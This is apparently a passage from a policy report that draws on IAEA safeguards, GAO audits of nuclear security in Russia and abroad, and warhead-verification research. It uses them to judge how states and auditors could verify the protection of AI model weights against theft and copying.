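Inspectors compare the 2.5 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) with the balance's standard deviation, σ, to judge whether measurement error could explain it. The IAEA's benchmark for σ at plutonium fuel plants is 0.5 per cent, or 1 kg in 200 kg, so the MUF is 2.5σ. That would trigger an investigation if the alarm threshold were 2σ, but not if it were 3σ. The lower threshold detects more thefts, but it also gives a false alarm in about one in 22 balances when nothing has been stolen, compared with one in 370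 for the higher threshold.

A theft of 8 kg from this plant would be obvious, at 8σ. The method works much less well at large plants. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the benchmark for σ is 1 per cent of the plutonium handled, which is 8 kg for a plant that handles 800 kg a year. A theft of 8 kg, one significant quantity, would then set off a 3σ alarm only about 2 per cent of the time. Large plants can improve on this by closing the balance much more often, and inspectors also have seals and cameras.

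A thief may also leave the records alone and empty the containers, so inspectors measure a random sample of them. Suppose a store has 200 canisters, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a thief who empties whole canisters needs four of them. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of canisters, *D* is the number the thief must empty, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing the theft. With β at 10 per cent, *n* is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or about 87.5, so inspectors check 88 canisters. A thief might instead take a little from many canisters, so inspectors also measure some of them very precisely.

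### Copying leaves no shortfall

The same balance can miss a theft of model weights. A developer starts the year with three copies of a model, makes two more and deletes one. An inspector finds four copies, so the MUF is (3 + 2 − 1) − 4 = 0. If an engineer had secretly copied the file to a private disk during the year, the MUF would still be zero. Better measurement would not help, because copying the file removes nothing from the developer's inventory.

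Losing material accounting is serious because the IAEA treats it as its fundamental measure and uses seals and cameras to complement it. Verification of weights has to rely on the complementary measures alone.

The difference matters most after a failure. When a seal breaks by accident or a camera stops recording, the IAEA can measure the material again to resolve the doubt. Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) reports that the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge, or an unbroken record, of Iran's enriched uranium. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had not returned by mid-November to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran had also not let them see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year. If they return,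 they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the last reliable figure. After a similar gap at a data centre, inspectors could find every file in place and still not know whether anyone had copied the weights.

Inspectors would have little hope of finding the copy by searching for it. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, but a disk holding a stolen model gives off nothing that distinguishes it from any other disk. If the thief has encrypted the file, its contents look like random numbers. Even if inspectors could read the file, they couldn't rely on its hash to identify it, because altering a single weight or compressing the file changes the hash.

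Further training makes identification harder still. A thief who retrains a stolen model gets a different file with many of the same abilities, whereas stolen plutonium is still plutonium after it is recast. The parties to an agreement would have to decide how much change makes it a new model.

The IAEA's detection goals don't carry over well either. A one-month limit for detecting a theft makes some sense when the thief needs a week or more to make bomb parts, but somebody with enough chips could start running a stolen model the same day. A plutonium thief also has to empty several canisters, which gives inspectors several chances to notice, whereas a thief of weights may need access to only one server.

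Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, makes a similar point about limits on training in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He argues that detecting a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the finished model "provides information, not a warning". He supports monitoring large training runs, however, because they need so many chips and so much power that inspectors could notice them before the model is complete. His argument counts against relying on inspections after the event, but it is compatible with continuous monitoring.

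The nuclear precedent is also weak for the United States and China, whose governments would have to accept the most demanding AI inspections. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA selects sites from a list the government offers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion for these states covers only material in "selected facilities". The IAEA does not try to show that they have no undeclared material elsewhere. A search for hidden copies of weights would therefore require both governments to accept more than nuclear safeguards do.

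### Seals, cameras and building plans

Much of the nuclear system would still work without a stock of material to weigh. A seal on a server rack shows whether somebody has opened the rack, however easy the contents are to copy. Inspectors could also verify a weight enclave's design by tracing its cables during construction, keeping a list of its essential equipment, and returning whenever the developer changed that equipment.

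The IAEA already relies more on seals and cameras where material is difficult to verify. It normally uses two such measures together in these cases, which increases confidence and reduces the need to check the material again. It has also defined a monitoring system that can notify an operator when inspectors have all the data they need before an irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. A data centre could use a similar system before scrapping a disk.

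Using two measures is even more important for weights. Suppose a site has 500 seals, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking by accident in a year. The chance that at least one breaks is about 39 per cent, and no recount could remove the doubt that follows. If a camera with the same failure rate watches each seal, the chance that both fail at the same place in a year is only about one in 2,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, but a power cut could disable both devices, and a dishonest guard could arrange for both to fail.

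Sceptics may also be setting a higher standard than nuclear inspectors have ever met. The IAEA's strongest conclusion about a state is that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It draws that conclusion when a broad evaluation finds no sign of any other use, and it acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance.

Daley also accepts that verification will never prove that nobody has cheated, and thinks it should aim to detect serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation.

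This is a fair reply, but a lack of signs is better evidence that no one is secretly building a bomb than that no one has secretly copied the weights. A bomb programme needs industrial plants, which are hard to hide and leave particles behind, while a copy may need only a disk.

### Counting chips instead

Inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects, even if they can't count copies of a model. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites that would be hard to find. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories to check how many chips they make. As with fuel assemblies, the number of chips unaccounted for should be zero.

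Baker considers how well nuclear verification would transfer to AI chips. The strongest systems for checking non-proliferation, limits on nuclear arms and bans on nuclear tests have no known major failures. But an earlier version of IAEA safeguards focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons in spite of inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Mayhew and colleagues quote a 1946 American report which warned that inspection would not be an adequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy as they liked.

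Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This conclusion applies to rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips, so it does not settle the question of theft.

A count of chips mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. The 810-gigabyte model described earlier needs at least 11 H100 chips. In a country with a million such chips, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.001 per cent of them to rule out one hidden running copy. A compressed copy would need even fewer chips. A government using the stolen model across a national research programme might need many thousands of chips, which a count would be much more likely to expose.

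Chip counts also have gaps. Wasil and colleagues note that a government could evade customs checks by using older chips or making its own. Inspectors would also have no right to count chips in a country that had not joined the agreement.

### A custody record from the first day

The most ambitious reply to the sceptics is to replace the stock count with a complete history of the model. A new model usually starts as random numbers. A chip inside a weight enclave could generate them, and the machines could encrypt everything they save from then on. Controlled hardware would hold the keys and release them only to approved software. Whenever a machine created, moved, opened or deleted a file, it would add a signed entry to a log that nobody could rewrite. Inspectors would keep their own records, using seals, cameras and counters on the outgoing lines.

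On the first day, there can be no stolen copy because the model does not exist yet. If no readable copy leaves on that day or any later one, there is none outside today, so inspectors never have to search the world for one. Courts use similar reasoning when they accept a blood sample because everyone who handled it signed for it.

Encryption helps because a stolen file is useless without its key, so inspectors could worry less about how many encrypted copies exist. But keys are much easier to copy than weights. A common type of key is only 32 bytes long, short enough for an engineer who saw it to write down by hand. A line capped at 10 kilobits per second would take about half a century to transmit a 2-terabyte file of weights but only a fortieth of a second to transmit the key.

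The developer should therefore keep the encrypted files behind the bandwidth cap as well, so that a thief has to steal both the files and the key.

### Training, checkpoints and staff

A custody record depends on the developer being able to train a large model without exposing its weights. During training, thousands of chips may hold parts of the model for months and constantly exchange updates, so the protected area has to include all of those chips and the connections between them. Confidential computing is generally not yet suitable for training at that scale, so for now the weights would be readable on the machines, and the record would depend on the walls, guards and cables around them.

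Training also produces many copies of the model, because developers regularly save checkpoints from which they can resume after a fault. A 90-day run that saves one every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints. At 2 terabytes each, they would take up more than 4,000 terabytes, so the developer will probably delete most of them. The log must cover every one, because the later checkpoints may be almost as capable as the finished model. But a log entry recording a checkpoint's deletion does not prove that nobody copied it first.

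After training, the developer may compress the model to run it more cheaply, adapt it for customers, or give researchers a copy to study. Each new version needs a record that continues from its source model's record. If a customer receives an adapted version without one, somebody could steal that version, and with it most of what made the original valuable, without leaving a gap in the original's log.

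Staff can undermine the record too. A log can show that approved software opened the weights, but not that an engineer had written the software to hide a few bits of the weights in each of the model's answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. These methods would be useful here because a colleague might notice something that no machine records.

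A custody record also would not detect someone using stolen know-how to train a similar model elsewhere, much as a state might build a secret enrichment plant. A count of chips might detect that training.

The record also depends on the hardware that signs it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. If the same key signed the custody log, they could fake its entries too. In an agreement between states, the host government would have physical access to the machines for years, and the other side would have to decide whether the hardware could withstand that.

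A gap in the record would be very expensive to repair. Inspectors might be able to show from other evidence that no copy of the weights got out during the gap. If they could not, the developer would have to train a new model from scratch to have one with a complete record.

### Weights older than the record

A custody record can't cover the time before its first entry. The IAEA often faces a similar problem, because a state may have run reactors for years before inspectors arrive, but the inspectors have physical evidence. They can use a reactor's operating records, which show how much heat it produced, to calculate how much plutonium it should have made, then compare that figure with the stock. This doesn't always give a complete account, and the United States has failed to account for some of the uranium it exported. Inspectors would learn even less from training logs, because the amount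 of computing that went into a model is unrelated to the number of copies people later made.

For an existing model, an inspector can only start the record now. The developer could encrypt every copy it knows about, delete the readable originals and move the keys into controlled hardware. The record could then provide evidence that nobody had taken the weights from those machines since then, but it could not rule out an earlier theft. Today's leading developers are far from being able to stop the most capable state hackers, so a rival government would have good reason to suspect that some existing models had already leaked.

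This problem should shrink as new models replace old ones. If every model trained after a certain date has a custody record, the models without one will become less important, provided the new models are trained from scratch. A developer that builds on an older model's weights inherits that model's uncertain history, and somebody who had stolen those weights could try to repeat the later training and end up with a similar model.

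An agreement to stop training more capable models would prevent this turnover. The strongest models would be those trained before the agreement, and they could remain the strongest for years without a complete custody record.

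## Has outside checking of nuclear security worked when the sites were secret?

IAEA safeguards inspectors don't judge how well a site is guarded, as an inspector of a developer's weight security would. The closest precedents are visits in which outsiders examined the fences, guards, locks and alarms around someone else's nuclear material. The United States has sent teams to check the security of uranium it exported, paid for better security at Russian weapons sites, and staged attacks on its own plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed much of this work, so the public record of what the visitors managed to see is unusually full.

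### Visits by permission

The United States exported an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for civilian use, and nearly all its cooperation agreements require the other country to protect such material adequately. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) found that none of the 27 agreements in force gave American officials a right to check this protection. Most only allowed the two sides to review it and consult about it. The IAEA's security guidelines are voluntary and give other countries no right to check either. American teams could therefore visit a site only when the host agreed.

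Teams from several departments and the national laboratories have made these visits since 1974, mostly to research reactors. They discuss the country's rules with its government, then walk round the site and compare it with the IAEA guidelines, which call for vaults, barriers, sensors, alarms and trained guards.

GAO reviewed the records of 55 visits made between 1994 and 2010. The sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. On the other seven, either the team couldn't assess the site or the paperwork was missing. The pass rate was therefore between 49 and 62 per cent, depending on how many of those seven would have passed. This isn't a fair estimate for foreign sites in general, because the teams prioritized countries with the most dangerous material and sites with poor past results.

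In 13 of the 21 cases where a site failed, the Americans took five years or more to return. A site that passed can also fall below the guidelines later, because a sensor breaks or a guard post loses its funding. Suppose the chance of this is one in ten each year. The chance that it has happened at some point is then 41 per cent after five years and 88 per cent after 20.

U.S. agencies aimed to visit every country that held a Category I quantity of American nuclear material once every five years. A Category I quantity is at least 2 kilograms of separated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium. Between 1987 and 2010, the agencies met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) identified 11 important sites, together holding almost 3,600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, that no American team had visited in at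 least 20 years.

Results were better at the sites that teams did reach. Between April 2009 and March 2015, 32 sites met the guidelines when a team first assessed them, and 13 did not. GAO gives the total as 43 rather than 45, but the pass rate was above 70 per cent with either total.

The quality of the visits also varied. Representatives of one site described theirs as a "tour" and received no written recommendations. Officials in another country said they had learned "quite a lot". At a third site, the team recommended fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. The visit had no legal force, but it led the host to start building a 12-foot fence, which GAO's own auditors saw when they went there later. They also saw an armed guard at the door, although the host still wouldn't let them into the building.

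American officials had more influence when the host country was asking for nuclear material. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for a licence to receive highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. The agencies later began to prioritise countries asking for low-enriched uranium. Once the uranium had arrived, the officials lost most of this influence. The United States can demand its material back if a country without nuclear weapons tests a bomb or ends its IAEA safeguards, but not because security is poor, and it has never used this right.

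### Counting thefts instead of visits

Energy Department officials told GAO that the best measure of the visits' success was the absence of theft. Nobody had stolen American material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. Officials also told GAO that the same facility still fell well short of the guidelines in 1990.

GAO objected that reported thefts are a poor gauge of security when the owner keeps incomplete accounts. Congress ordered the agencies to trace the exported highly enriched uranium, and in 1993 they could verify the location of only 1,160 of the 17,500 kilograms. An owner that can't verify the location of 93 per cent of its material has little reason to expect to hear about a theft. The Energy Department completed a first inventory of exported highly enriched uranium in 2013, but not of plutonium.

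Copying weights leaves nothing missing, so even a perfect inventory would not detect it. A developer's statement that it knows of no theft of its weights should therefore count for even less than the Energy Department's statement about nuclear material did.

### Why the agencies did not want a right of access

GAO recommended in 2011 that American negotiators seek a right of access in new and renewed agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, all disagreed. They thought the right was unnecessary and feared that asking for it would strain sensitive relationships. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gaps in U.S. Nuclear Tracking*, the NRC complained that GAO had not given "sufficient weight to foreign sovereign responsibilities" for protecting nuclear material.

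The agencies had some good arguments. A country that stores uranium on its territory has a strong interest in keeping it from thieves, and may know about local threats that it can't share. American embassy staff and laboratory specialists also notice things between formal visits. Before each export, the foreign government confirms in writing that it will honour the agreement. GAO replied that these assurances describe intentions at the time of the transfer, while an agreement often runs for 30 years. The 21 visits that found substandard sites also suggest that a host's self-interest isn't always enough to keep material secure, and AI developers' self-interest may not always be enough to protect model weights.

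The most awkward objection, raised by the Energy Department and the NRC, was that partners might demand equal access to American sites that held their material. GAO accepted the point and added a warning about national security to its recommendation. An agreement between the United States and China on model weights would immediately face the same problem, since neither government could inspect the other's data centres without opening its own. But stronger terms are possible, as GAO noted that the arrangements the United States had recently negotiated with India included better access.

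By 2015 the Energy Department agreed that its teams should visit the neglected sites, but it considered the recommendation already carried out. It said some hosts had delayed or refused visits for political reasons. GAO replied that the department might not have requested visits to all 11 sites. The status page for GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) now lists the recommendation as implemented. The explanation concerns visits to Category I sites "to the extent practicable given access concerns" and relies on work the department finished in 2014, before the report came out. It doesn't mention the seven Category II sites among the 11, so an outsider can't tell from it whether anybody has visited them.

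### What Russia kept closed

The Russian programme started from a much worse position. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had about 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. To protect this material, it had relied on watching workers and punishing them severely. From 1993 the US Energy Department paid for fences, vault doors, cameras, alarms and inventory systems. The Defense Department and later the Energy Department did similar work at warhead sites. Together they had spent more than $2.2 billion in Russia and other countries by the end of September 2006.

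The Energy Department wanted its teams inside each building to confirm what material was there, design suitable protection, and check that contractors had installed it properly and that staff used it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), the teams could enter every building at naval fuel sites and 88 per cent of those at civilian sites, but only 27 per cent at nuclear weapons laboratories. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found almost no change two years later, with 98 of 133 buildings still closed to the teams in the weapons complex, which held most of Russia's material.

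The Russian Ministry of Defence revealed even less about its warheads. It told the Americans that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations, but it wouldn't say where they were or how many storage sites they contained. The Defense Department delivered the fencing. In spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had put up 42 kilometres and was more than two years behind schedule. GAO points out that the ministry gave only the length of the fence, so the Americans couldn't match any of it to a particular site.

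Two plants that assemble and dismantle Russian warheads remained closed through the end of this period. In November 2004 the Energy Department tried to encourage an exchange by showing senior Russian officials some of its most sensitive sites, including Pantex in Texas, the only American plant that does the same work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that Rosatom, the Russian atomic energy agency, refused to reciprocate and also turned down help that would have required no access.

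The auditors met the same resistance. Rosatom let GAO's staff travel to Russia, then told them they couldn't visit any of its facilities because they weren't on a list of 185 approved Americans. A 2001 access agreement had created the list. The Energy Department had hoped the agreement would open more buildings, but officials on both sides told GAO that in some cases it had reduced American access.

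### Spending money on rooms nobody had seen

Some American teams went ahead with security upgrades in buildings they hadn't seen. The Energy Department spent about $1 million on a building at the Snezhinsk weapons laboratory that its staff had never entered. At Sarov, another weapons laboratory, a team gave Russian staff components to install in closed buildings. A panel of American specialists later judged that the risk of theft at Sarov was still high. At the Tomsk-7 site, the team didn't verify what it was protecting and installed its systems around material that would be of little use to a bomb-maker. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by carefully testing the controls on a model that the developer has offered for inspection, while the valuable model runs on another cluster.

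Entering a building did not guarantee good results either. GAO's auditors visited nine sites with new American equipment and saw problems at three:

- At one, staff had left the gate to a central store open and unattended so that they didn't have to use its combination locks.
- At another, the guards ignored metal detectors that the visitors themselves had set off, the radiation monitors at the exits didn't work, and a thief could easily have cut the exposed alarm cables.
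- The last site had received heavy containers that bolt to the floor. Some stood empty while staff kept nuclear material in the old ones, and guards didn't check the identity of people entering the storage areas.

Nearly all of this equipment existed and would have looked fine in a photograph. An inspector would have had to watch the gate for a while, or walk through the detector, to learn that it gave little protection.

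### Photographs, video and a director's signature

In January 2000 the Energy Department issued rules on what its teams could accept when a site refused to let them in. The department would pay only after the site supplied the agreed evidence. Over the next few years the two sides tried or discussed several substitutes for a normal visit.

| Substitute | What it could show | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
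| Photographs and video, before and after the work | That equipment stood in a room when somebody filmed it | The department used them to assess part of one building at Snezhinsk, but had gone no further by 2003 |
| A visit by a single team member | Whether the equipment was there, and something of its condition | Allowed under the 2000 rules |
| A certificate signed by the site's director | What the director was willing to put in writing | Allowed under the 2000 rules |
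| Remote video monitoring | What a camera could see without an American in the room | Helped work go ahead at some closed sites by 2007 |
| One new store to replace many old buildings | The security of a building that held fewer old secrets | One weapons site agreed in principle, but had no final agreement by 2003 |
| Permanent cameras to watch daily operations | Whether guards were present and staff followed procedures | Rosatom refused them at all its sites |

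Permanent cameras came closest to solving the problem of the open gate. After GAO recommended long-term monitoring in 2001, the Energy Department developed a system that used ordinary video cameras. The department had rejected an earlier Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scheme for scoring 30 elements of a site's security because it was too complicated and slow. In September 2002 a senior official at Russia's atomic energy ministry, which later became Rosatom, wrote that he agreed with the principle of the camera system, but he did not give permission to install anything.

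By then the department had bought cameras for the ministry's sites. In 2007, GAO found 367 of them still in storage. The department had spent about $270,000 storing them and other unused equipment. Five sites had working systems, none of which were sites Rosatom controlled.

Russian officials were thus more willing to let the Americans confirm that security equipment, such as a door, had been installed than to let them monitor whether staff used it properly. A photograph shows a single moment chosen by the host, while a permanent camera also records shift patterns, the number of guards and their mistakes, all of which would be useful to a spy. AI developers may similarly show an auditor the settings of an access system but refuse a continuous feed of its alarms.

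### Security after the visitors left

One Russian site shows how security equipment can deteriorate when outsiders can't check it. The Energy Department finished its upgrades there in 1998, but Russia kept American officials out from 1999 until 2002. When they returned in September 2002, they found the equipment in what GAO calls "a severe state of disrepair". The department spent about $800,000 on repairs and expected the work to last into 2007.

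Lack of access was only one cause. The department had also handed over the system without a specific plan for maintaining it, and the site had failed to maintain it on its own. Nobody can say how early a visitor would have noticed the damage, but a visitor in 2000 could have found some of it two years sooner. A verifier who relied on the 1998 inspection would have believed for four years that the site was secure.

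A site in Belarus deteriorated in a similar way, although there the United States stopped the visits. The Energy Department finished a first round of upgrades in December 1997, but American sanctions then prevented further work. When a team returned in June 2003, it found several weaknesses that needed immediate attention. A verification scheme between two governments can lose access to a site because of an unrelated dispute started by either side.

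Officials at three of the four Russian research institutes that GAO visited doubted that they could pay for yearly maintenance once American help ended. Russian law also required security equipment to be certified. Some of the American equipment wasn't, so the Russian government might refuse to pay for its upkeep.

The department's own statistics overstated its progress. It counted a building as "secured" after the first quick improvements, such as bricked-up windows and stronger doors. Of the 175 buildings counted this way by late 2006, 51 still lacked the full set of improvements. The missing ones included most of the protections against theft by staff, which the department considered the greatest threat. GAO asked the department to change how it measured progress. A developer that reports how many of its clusters have "enhanced protection" could mislead readers in the same way without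 saying anything false.

The United States was improving 44 permanent warhead storage sites and planned to help Russia maintain the equipment, but the Russian Ministry of Defence had not agreed to any procedure for follow-up visits. GAO warned that without visits or some acceptable alternative, the United States would not be able to tell whether the upgrades still worked.

Russia ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation with the United States in December 2014, after the American sanctions over Ukraine. At one site, the US Energy Department had upgraded three of 11 buildings. Russian officials said they would finish the other eight with their own money, but gave no assurances about how much they would do or when.

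When GAO published *Nuclear Nonproliferation* in 2020, American officials and outside experts had little specific information about the state of any Russian site. They knew that Russia had tightened some regulations and was spending something on security, though probably too little to replace the American money. The outside experts' informed guess was that Russian sites had likely kept up their defences against intruders but were probably not well enough protected against their own staff. The United States had spent more than $1 billion on material security in Russia over two decades, but the Americans' knowledge started to go out of date as soon as the visits stopped.

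### Reviews by invitation

At a government's request, the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends a team of experts from several countries to review how the state protects its nuclear material. American specialists often join these teams. According to GAO, IPPAS had completed 49 missions in about 30 countries by December 2010.

The reviewers usually begin with the country's laws and regulators, then visit one or more facilities chosen with the host. They can examine access controls, guards and computer security in some detail. Their report goes to the host government, which decides whether anyone else may read it. Most reports stay confidential, although Canada released an edited version of the report from its 2015 review.

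Confidentiality makes the reviews more useful to the host. A government can show foreign experts a weak fence without worrying that a neighbour will hear about it or that the result will cost anyone an export licence. But outsiders learn very little. GAO could work out how often the American visits found adequate security because it had the agencies' records. Outsiders can't do this for IPPAS, and the governments most worried about what a review might find can choose not to request one.

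AI developers could set up something similar quite quickly, with security engineers from several companies reviewing one member at its request. These reviews would probably improve the developers' security, but a rival government would learn only that a review had taken place, unless the developer also published the main findings and invited the team back to check the fixes.

### Inspectors who stay, and staged attacks

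American law gives outside inspectors much more access at nuclear power plants. A plant's operator must give the NRC's resident inspectors an office and the same access as employees, and must make sure that staff don't warn one another that an inspector is coming. To protect the inspectors' independence, the NRC has traditionally limited them to seven years at one plant. They spend most of their time on reactor safety and leave detailed security inspections to specialists, but they walk through the plant every day and have a good chance of noticing security problems such as a gate that is always open.

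The NRC also tests the guards by staging attacks. A mock assault team with laser weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Federal law has required such an exercise at each plant at least once every three years since 2005.

In the 1990s the mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants they tested, even though the plants knew about the exercises well in advance. When Congress's auditors reviewed the programme in 2003, they found that plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist methods and used unrealistic weapons. A plant that passed had therefore shown only that it could stop a weak attack it had prepared for.

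The NRC made the exercises more frequent and more realistic, and most plants have since passed. But in 2004 the industry hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the assault team, which created a conflict of interest because Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. AI developers that pay their own evaluators have a comparable conflict. The public sees only combined results from the nuclear exercises, because the details of a successful attack would help a real attacker.

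People have cheated in these tests too. In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12 in Tennessee, the department's main store of highly enriched uranium, had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 test. In July 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outer wall of the building that holds the uranium. Some of the cameras were broken, and after frequent false alarms, the guards expected nothing serious. The equipment had decayed even though the government owned the site, could inspect it whenever it liked and had spent heavily on its defences.

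### Where access worked

Secrecy alone doesn't explain where the Americans succeeded in improving nuclear security in Russia. The Russian Navy asked the U.S. Energy Department for help securing its warheads in 1998, and by January 2003 the department had improved security at 33 of the Navy's 36 sites. Those sites included piers where submarines loaded nuclear missiles, which were surely as sensitive as many of the buildings that other Russian agencies kept closed. GAO attributed the rapid progress to the Navy's cooperation.

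Access was also good at the two chemical weapons depots where the Defense Department worked. Russia had already declared its chemical stockpile under an international treaty, and foreign inspectors visited the depots from time to time. American officials thought this made it easier for Russia to let the Defense Department in. A developer that already gives a national regulator access might likewise give up less by letting in another outside inspector.

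Other projects avoided secret buildings. The Energy Department supplied trucks, railcars and armoured containers for moving nuclear material and could check them without entering a weapons plant, so this work moved ahead while the building programme stalled. At a civilian fuel plant in Novosibirsk, the department paid for one new store to replace nine dilapidated buildings. A weight enclave could have the same advantage if its designers kept research secrets out of the rooms that inspectors need to see.

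The host's motives mattered in every case. The Navy wanted equipment, and countries that had applied for uranium wanted their licences. By September 2006 Rosatom's deputy head was saying that Russia no longer needed American help, and the United States had little left to offer in exchange for access. These are only a few cases, and other differences between the agencies may explain some of the results. Still, they give little reason to expect a government to open its most secret sites to a rival out of goodwill.

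In January 2003 the American government stopped most aid to Russian sites that supported deployed weapons, because better security there might strengthen Russia's nuclear forces. Governments that advise each other on protecting weights would have a similar worry, since the advice could make it harder for their own spies to steal the other's weights.

The surest way to secure foreign uranium was to remove it. One country refused American security upgrades at a research reactor for nine years, and the dispute ended only when all its highly enriched uranium was gone. By 2011 the United States had taken back more than 1,240 kilograms from two dozen places. Deleting model weights doesn't provide the same assurance, because a copy may survive. Storing weights in fewer places would still leave fewer sites to monitor.

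### What to look for in AI audits

A national regulator could in principle give its inspectors the kind of legal access that the NRC has, which doesn't require an invitation. Checks between rival states would start closer to the Russian case. The outside evaluations that developers announced in 2026 mostly examine models, so they don't yet show which pattern AI companies will follow, but a few simple figures from future security audits would.

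Audits should report how often auditors were refused entry, sorted by how sensitive each location is. In Russia, no buildings were closed to American teams at naval fuel sites, but 12 per cent were closed at civilian sites and 73 per cent at weapons laboratories. If auditors can enter nearly every office and customer-facing server room but few of the clusters that hold a developer's newest weights, their overall access rate will be high but will reveal little about how well those weights are protected. Audits should also report the checks that produced no result, since seven of the 55 American visits produced none.

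Without describing the weaknesses they find, auditors could also publish how long a developer takes to repair each serious one and how long they take to return and test the repair. Intervals of weeks would be a clear improvement on the American visits. If the median is a year, the developer will have replaced much of the system before anyone tests the repair.

Auditors need a separate test for whether controls stop working over time. Suppose an auditor checks 20 controls in March on an agreed date, and all of them work. In September the auditor repeats the checks without notice, and six fail. If the remaining controls keep failing at that rate, about half of the original 20 will have stopped working within a year of the March audit. But some of the six may have worked properly only on the day of the first visit. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor could announce a random half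 of the September checks in advance. If the announced checks go much better than the surprise ones, the developer has been preparing for its inspectors, as the nuclear plants did when they brought in extra guards.

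## Can an instrument answer a question about a secret object without revealing it?

While Russia kept American security teams out of its warhead plants, scientists from the two countries were looking for a way to check a warhead without looking inside it. A treaty that required each side to dismantle warheads would need such a check, because a country could hand over dummies and keep the real weapons. But no government will let a rival learn its warhead designs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries build the bomb. The inspector therefore has to become confident that the object in a sealed container is a genuine warhead and learn nothing else about it. A government checking how well a rival guards its model weights would have a similar problem, because the rival would want to keep its security plan secret.

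### Counting what the owner has covered

For decades, American and Russian negotiators mostly avoided the problem. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the two countries' treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and used agreed rules to work out the number of warheads. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors check how many a missile actually carried.

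The inspectors chose a missile at a base. The host opened the missile's front section, put a separate cover over each warhead and let the inspectors count the covered shapes. If the host said one of the shapes was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons.

Counting covers was enough because New START set a ceiling. A country that wants to exceed a ceiling will try to hide warheads, so it has no reason to pass off a dummy as a real one. It would have a reason to do that if it had promised to dismantle warheads and wanted to cheat.

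The earlier INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the two as identical from outside but with different arrangements of warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, without opening the missile. The reading was too coarse to show how a warhead was made. Mayhew and colleagues mention using deliberately low-sensitivity sensors as one way to protect a design.

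New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has yet used an instrument to confirm that a particular object is a genuine warhead.

### Attributes and templates

Researchers have developed two kinds of test for this. An attribute test checks whether an object has certain agreed properties, such as containing more than a given mass of plutonium. A template test checks whether the object's radiation matches that of a reference warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

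A detailed radiation measurement would reveal much of the design, so either test normally needs an information barrier, which measures the object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes a typical layout. The detectors and the electronics that compare their readings with the thresholds sit inside a sealed enclosure. The display, controls and power supply are outside, and everything that crosses the boundary goes through a filter that passes only unclassified information.

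Attribute tests are easier to arrange because they need no reference warhead, but they are also easier to cheat. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out that once the parties have agreed on the thresholds, the host knows exactly which tricks will work. If a warhead contained 4 kg of plutonium and the threshold were 2 kg, the host could remove nearly half the plutonium and still pass. Raising the threshold to 3.9 kg would prevent this but would reveal almost exactly how much plutonium the warhead contains.

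Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if the inspector may choose the questions. Suppose the mass is between 0 and 8 kg. The inspector asks whether it is above 4 kg, then above 2 or 6 kg depending on the answer, and so on. After ten answers, the inspector knows the mass to within 8 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the thresholds and the number of tests in advance.

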